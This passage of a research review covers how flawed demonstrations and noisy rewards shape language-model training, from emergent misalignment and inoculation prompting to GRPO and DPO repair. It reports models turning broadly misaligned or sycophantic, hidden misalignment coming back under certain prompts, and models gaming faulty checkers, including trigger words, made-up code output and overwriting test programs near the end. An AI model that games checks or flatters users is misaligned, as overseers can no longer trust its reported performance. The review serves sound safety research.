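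Human-written data caused a separate problem. After only five to ten training steps, GPT-4o started giving rambling answers, some nasty enough to count as misaligned. This happened with both good and bad human data, and it became less common when GPT-4o lightly rewrote the demonstrations first. The cause therefore seems more likely to be the model's unfamiliarity with the writing than the mistakes in the data. Wang and colleagues don't rule out that human data could cause true emergent misalignment, especially if it is more clearly malicious.

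The chemistry results suggest the opposite. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) collected questions from an online forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more.

Even the best-rated answers had this effect, so mistakes can't fully explain it. Fine-tuning on forum posts may have weakened the models' earlier safety training, a possibility Zhang and colleagues raise for emergent misalignment in general. The additional harm from downvoted answers could come from errors, rudeness or carelessness, because votes don't measure only correctness. The study's results may also conflict less with those of Wang and colleagues than they appear to, because one of its two main scores partly reflects coherence, whereas Wang and colleagues excluded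 incoherent models.

The apparent intent behind a faulty demonstration matters in some cases. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the user in the examples requested insecure code for educational purposes, which gave an innocent reason for writing it.

Demonstrations without bad intent can also make a model misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not after training on popular ones. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still treats the odd answers as a sign of malice. Another possibility is that the answers are unlike those of a normal assistant, and that moving away from that role is enough to cause misalignment.

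None of these studies compared the effects of presenting the same wrong answers as honest mistakes and as sabotage, or mixed specialists' real mistakes into correct demonstrations at the rate they naturally occur. The available evidence suggests that occasional honest errors have little effect outside their subject. Training sets in which 5% of answers were deliberately bad produced no misaligned responses, and a set made up entirely of human mathematical mistakes produced very few. The evidence is less reassuring about advice that is often careless, because audits of the hardest specialist test questions have found error rates near 25%, the proportion at which bad health advice began to cause misalignment.

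### Asking for the fault during training

If context changes what a model learns from a fault, developers can add context themselves. In inoculation prompting, they leave the faulty response unchanged but add an instruction that explicitly asks for the fault. After training, they use the model without the instruction. Two groups developed the method independently in 2025 and agreed on the name.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned both habits. When every training example instead began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

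They then added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, solutions that cheat on tests, and unpopular tastes. This almost eliminated the broad misalignment in each case, but the models still showed the narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, even without the added sentence.

The instruction probably works by making the faulty response more likely before training. Suppose a model gives a faulty response a probability of 1% without the instruction and 80% with it. The loss on that response is 4.6 in the first case and 0.22 in the second, so training with the instruction puts much less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In line with this, a similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the fault had no protective effect.

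Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, asked for the specific fault in each of four datasets:

| Fault that the data teaches | Added instruction | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Code written only to pass the visible test | Make the code work only on that test | More correct solutions and less cheating |
| High ratings for any restaurant review that mentions ambiance | Rate such reviews higher | The best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy |
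| Agreement with whatever answer the user proposes | Treat the user's answer as correct | Usually less agreement with wrong answers, often with a small loss of accuracy on the trained task |
| Abuse in persuasive replies to online posts | Write an abusive reply | Less abuse with four of the five wordings |

Every demonstration for the coding task was a cheat, but with two of the task's four wordings the model solved more problems after training than before. It could still learn syntax and format from the demonstrations. The third dataset contained no wrong answers, because the user was always right, yet the model learned to flatter from these demonstrations, which never showed it disagreeing.

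The method is sensitive to small changes of wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions usually work best if they already bring out the fault before training, so they can be tested in advance, but this test fails if the original model ignores or refuses the request. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that common inoculation prompts often failed to bring out bad advice or broader misalignment. Wichers and colleagues also found signs that the protection weakens with longer training, and two of their six models became more likely to produce the fault on request.

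Developers can write an instruction only for a fault they know about, which is the most important limit for expert demonstrations. An instruction about a bias they have noticed, such as the one about ambiance, saves them from finding and correcting every affected example, but they can't write one for a misconception they share with their experts.

### Does the misalignment disappear or only become hidden?

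Correct demonstrations can reverse emergent misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 training steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Further training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

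Those figures come from ordinary questions, and some prompts can bring the behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three remedies: mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three reduced misalignment on standard tests, but the resulting models could still become broadly misaligned when a prompt contained certain cues.

The cues that bring back the trained behaviour are hard to predict. In one inoculation experiment, a model returned to a Hitler persona when its instructions resembled the inoculation prompt, and also when they contradicted it, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Tan and colleagues had already found that a short instruction about the kind of code the model writes could make an inoculated model misaligned again, although the instruction called for nothing harmful outside code.

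*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial way to predict such cues. Prompts that bring back more of the suppressed behaviour tend to produce internal activity more like that of the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicts their effect better than similarity in wording does. A developer could use it to choose which prompts to test first, but only after identifying the fault and writing an inoculation prompt for it.

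## Can later feedback or reinforcement learning repair the damage?

Most of the models described so far stopped training after SFT. The preference feedback or reinforcement learning that usually follows could undo what they learned from bad demonstrations. In experiments, this works well when the feedback is correct, but much less reliably when its source also makes mistakes.

### Reinforcement learning with correct rewards

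A common form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. The reward r is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes an attempt more or less probable according to its advantage:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

If two of eight attempts are right, the advantage is 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

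Misra and colleagues tested whether GRPO can repair a model trained on corrupted solutions. They used the small base model OLMo-2-1B and 6,913 correct solutions to GSM8K word problems. A program inserted an error into a solution and recalculated the later lines, so that the mistake carried through as a person's would. The researchers varied four things:

- the type of error, from the six they had found in the model's own failed attempts
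- its position, in the first or last equation
- which part was wrong: the trace, the final answer or both
- the share of corrupted solutions, from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points

That makes 6 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 360 corrupted training sets, plus one with no errors. They ran SFT on each of the 361 sets, then GRPO on the full GSM8K training set with correct answers.

After SFT alone, accuracy within two attempts fell from 43.61% with correct solutions to an average of 13.80% when every solution was corrupted. A correct trace followed by a wrong answer did the most damage, and a wrong trace followed by the right answer did the least. Errors in the first equation did more damage than errors in the last, probably because they spoiled more of the solution.

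GRPO removed almost all of these differences. At every level of corruption, average accuracy ended within half a point of the 60.71% that the model reached after SFT on correct solutions. With the worst of the 360 corrupted sets, accuracy ended only 1.83 points below that figure. Accuracy after SFT had almost no correlation with accuracy after GRPO.

The researchers then replaced the solutions with three-line examples of adding random numbers. Some of the sums were right, and others were nonsense, such as 655 + 115 = 26.

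| SFT data | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| GSM8K solutions, all corrupted (average) | about 60% |
| Eight correct sums | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong sums | 69.30% |

The model can't have learned arithmetic from eight wrong sums. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the model the form of a solution, and that the model then finds the reasoning through reinforcement learning. Without SFT, the model formatted its responses badly, and the marking program accepted only answers in an exact format. Given 32 attempts per problem, the model trained with GRPO alone solved 80.1% of the problems, so it was often able to solve them, but not reliably.

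The gap between eight wrong sums and eight right ones may be chance, since there is no obvious reason why the wrong ones should work better. The general advantage of sums over full solutions is harder to attribute to chance. Apart from the eight correct sums, nearly all the sets of 8 to 256 sums led to better results than any of the 361 sets of solutions. Misra and colleagues suggest that long training on detailed solutions narrows the range of approaches the model tries during GRPO.

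The experiment tested one small model on one set of easy problems, with a reward based on correct answers. A developer who had those answers could also have used them to discard most of the corrupted solutions before SFT. Accuracy depends only on the final answer, so the results don't show whether the model's written reasoning recovered as fully as its answers did.

### Preference feedback from an unreliable judge

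Many tasks have no answer key, so developers ask people which of two responses is better. Ye and colleagues studied what happens when both the demonstrations and these comparisons are unreliable. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, they used a smaller model in place of fallible people. One copy wrote the demonstrations, and another learned to compare responses.

SFT on the flawed demonstrations took the larger model past its supervisor but left it well below its level with correct data, so preference feedback had plenty of room to help. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. If y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, p the model's probability and p₀ its probability before DPO, the loss for one pair is

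−log σ(βm), where m = log [p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)] − log [p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)]

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The margin m measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response, and β controls how far it needs to move. When β is 3, m must reach about 0.73 to bring σ(βm) to 90%. A margin of that size roughly doubles the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one. When β is 0.03, m must reach about 73.

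DPO added little or nothing to SFT when the comparisons were unreliable. In one series of DPO rounds on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 35.9% after the first round to 34.1% after the fourth. DPO did improve the model when the comparisons came from a perfect judge with access to the right answers.

β is hard to choose. The model has to change a lot to lose the errors it learned in SFT, and a small β gave the best results when the comparisons were perfect. When the comparisons were unreliable, a small β lowered accuracy because the model learned to give answers the judge wrongly preferred. A large β prevented this but also kept the model close to its faulty starting point.

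Versions of DPO designed to tolerate noisy preferences did not solve the problem. After four rounds, three of them scored between 33.9% and 35.3%. Ye and colleagues point out that the theoretical guarantees for some of these methods assume mistakes are random, but the small model's mistakes were systematic.

### Correcting the demonstrations instead

Ye and colleagues propose using the same comparisons to improve the demonstrations. Their method, iterative label refinement, repeats five steps:

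1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it has not seen, since it may repeat memorised mistakes on its own half.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new response with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration if the judge prefers the new response. In the main experiments, at most 15% of the dataset can change in each round, and the judge's most confident choices go first.
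5. Train a fresh copy of the base model on the revised dataset.

Because each round starts again from the base model, the final model can differ greatly from the first SFT model without inheriting its errors.

Ye and colleagues say the data improves as long as the judge picks the better response more than half the time. That holds if the new responses are at least as accurate as the old ones. Let u be the share of prompts where only the new response is right, v the share where only the old demonstration is right, and a the judge's accuracy on those prompts. Ignoring the 15% limit, the share of correct demonstrations changes by

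au − (1 − a)v

Suppose a judge compares each demonstration with an answer from a model trained on the demonstrations, and keeps the correct one 60% of the time when only one is correct. If only the model is right in 20% of cases and only the demonstration is right in another 20%, one round repairs 12% of the demonstrations and spoils 8%, a gain of four points. If only the model is right in just 10% of cases, the same judge makes the data two points worse. A misconception shared by the demonstrations and the judge is harder to repair, because the model will seldom propose the right answer and the judge will tend to reject it when the model does.

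Refinement beat DPO in all four main settings, but never by more than about eight points. Two of the settings tested school mathematics, one tested SQL database queries and one tested following instructions safely. In the GSM8K series where DPO fell to 34.1%, refinement reached 38.5% after three rounds and 37.9% after four. When a perfect judge made the comparisons, the accuracy of the revised demonstrations approached or passed that of a model trained on correct data. Replacing demonstrations without a judge made the results worse on every task.

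Ye and colleagues also tested the method with online workers under time pressure, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest. Another worker later replaced this with a model's correct explanation.

Over two rounds, refinement improved Llama 3 70B more than DPO did. Part of that gain could reflect style, because GPT-4o judged the results and the workers' own answers were short. The workers also seem to have been fairly good at comparing answers, since Ye and colleagues note that the results most resemble their simulations with unreliable demonstrations but reliable comparisons. Feedback from people who can't tell which of two answers is right would be a harder test.

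### Random errors in the reward

Automatic checks make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these mistakes. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers because they are written in a different notation, such as "1/2" instead of "0.5".

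An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. Let ρ⁻ be the chance that the checker rejects a right answer and ρ⁺ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If both error rates equal η, J is 1 − 2η, the factor in Angluin and Laird's analysis of noisy labels. When 40% of rewards are wrong, right answers receive an average reward of 0.6 and wrong answers 0.4, so a model that maximises its reward should always give the right answer. SFT on demonstrations with a 40% error rate would instead teach the model to match that rate.

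*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tests whether learning fails beyond some level of noise, using Python programming tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model learns more slowly as J falls towards zero, learns nothing at zero, and gets worse when J is negative. Noise can also lower the final score. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards.

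Some models tolerate a lot of random noise in the rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) in which Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.85%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed, which J alone doesn't predict.

If developers know the error rates, they can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces each observed reward R with

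(R − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

In the paper's main experiments, 10% of wrong answers are accepted (ρ⁺) and 20% of right answers are rejected (ρ⁻). The correction therefore gives accepted answers a reward of 1.29 and rejected answers −0.14, so that the average reward is 1 for right answers (0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, allowing for rounding) and 0 for wrong ones. Averaged over six mathematics tests, Qwen and Llama models trained with this correction scored nearly as well as those trained with error-free rewards.

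Rising scores don't always mean that the model learned from the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One possible reason is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so 3.8% of the time. Random rewards barely helped other model families or made them worse. This matters for this research as a whole because 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model used Qwen.

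### Errors that a model can exploit

A checker's systematic error depends on something in the response, such as a word or a format, so a model can learn to trigger it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared such errors with random ones on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with a correct checker raised the accuracy of OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base from about 20% to about 90%.

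| Checker's error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes, at 20% or 50% | Slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects all answers in English | A longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
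| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Rejecting correct answers did limited harm because the models found other ways to get answers accepted. When the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that interfered with the language detector. Such workarounds would not be possible if a checker rejected every answer in a whole subject.

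The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different habits. A model can write "Certainly!" and still do the sum properly. But when it was rewarded for "python", it began to write code that it couldn't run and made up the output. To measure this link, Egashira and colleagues take the responses that contain a trigger and calculate their average advantage under a correct checker. Common triggers led to collapse when this average was negative and usually to a plateau when it was positive.

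The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the final results. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse final results. Egashira and colleagues think the one-sided error taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

These triggers are artificial, but similar failures occur with ordinary checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which a language model judge tended to accept responses that opened with phrases typical of reasoning. By the end, 94.26% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

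### When the answer key is wrong

The expert who writes the demonstrations is a likely source of wrong rewards. An expert who misreads a problem will write a faulty solution and may also supply its wrong final answer as the answer key for reinforcement learning.

The effect of a wrong answer in the key depends on whether the model ever gives that answer. For example, the key for the café's bottles might list 28 instead of 43. If the model sometimes misreads the breakage in the same way, GRPO rewards those attempts. If the key lists 7,000,000, no attempt will match it, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. But SFT would train the model on either wrong answer.

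Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared these cases in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some entries in the answer key either with text the model was unlikely to write or with wrong answers it had just given. The table shows the model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests, which was 24.8% before training.

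| Wrong answers in the key | Unlikely answers | Unlikely answers, with refinement | Model's own wrong answers | Model's own wrong answers, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

The model still gained 11 points when 90% of the answer keys were unlikely answers, although only about 80 problems had a usable key. It ended below its starting point when the same share were wrong answers the model itself had given.

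The columns marked "with refinement" show results for a remedy called online label refinement. Early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate even on problems with wrong keys, apparently because the model was learning from the problems with correct keys. After this early period, the method replaces a problem's key with the model's most common answer if the share of attempts giving that answer has been rising and it has also been the most common answer over training so far. In a run where half the keys were wrong, more than 90% of the answers that met both conditions were correct.

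The remedy relies on a vote, so it fails if the model consistently makes the same mistake as the expert. The results are also uneven. Refinement worked better with 50% of the model's own wrong answers than with 30%, so small differences between settings mean little.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) challenges earlier claims that models can learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that the supposedly wrong answers included some correct ones, and Gupta and Joshi put the share at 16.4% in one such dataset. After Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers, models trained on the remaining wrong ones did 8% to 10% worse on mathematics than models trained on correct answers. Real human annotation errors in a database-query task lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%, and improved versions of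 the GRPO training algorithm did not help.

Gupta and Joshi report that one correction to the reward formula also failed on wrong answers drawn from a model's own errors, even when they supplied the true noise rates. The formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted, but this kind of key is more likely to accept one particular mistake.

### When does repair work?

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct answer only if the model sometimes gives it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. That chance is 83% when p is 20%, 7.7% when p is 1%, and 0.8% when p is 0.1%.

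A model that very rarely succeeds can still recover if training is long. The worst SFT model in Misra and colleagues' experiment solved only about 0.04% of problems in two attempts, yet it recovered. At that rate, 320,000 attempts (40,000 steps of eight attempts each) would include about 60 correct ones, and each success makes later ones more likely. But a model that lacks a necessary fact may never succeed. Yang and colleagues exclude such problems from their study because solving them requires outside knowledge.

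Repair also needs a source of correct information other than the model's own answers. Several methods have no such source and instead reward the model for agreeing with its most common answer. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% during this kind of training, while the reward rose.

A small amount of reliable checking can prevent this. In another study in the review, correct labels for 20% of the problems stopped the collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct checker at one step in ten largely removed the plateaus. They had to use it at every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases, the models still kept the habits that triggered the faulty checker.

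Bad demonstrations matter more when the checker has a weakness, because they can show the model how to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could overwrite the program that tested their code. Without SFT on demonstrations, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance stopped improving. Of six models first trained on demonstrations of which only 1.2% contained cheating, two began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Correct rewards erased the arithmetic errors learned from Misra and colleagues' demonstrations, but rewards from a checker that accepts cheating do not discourage it.
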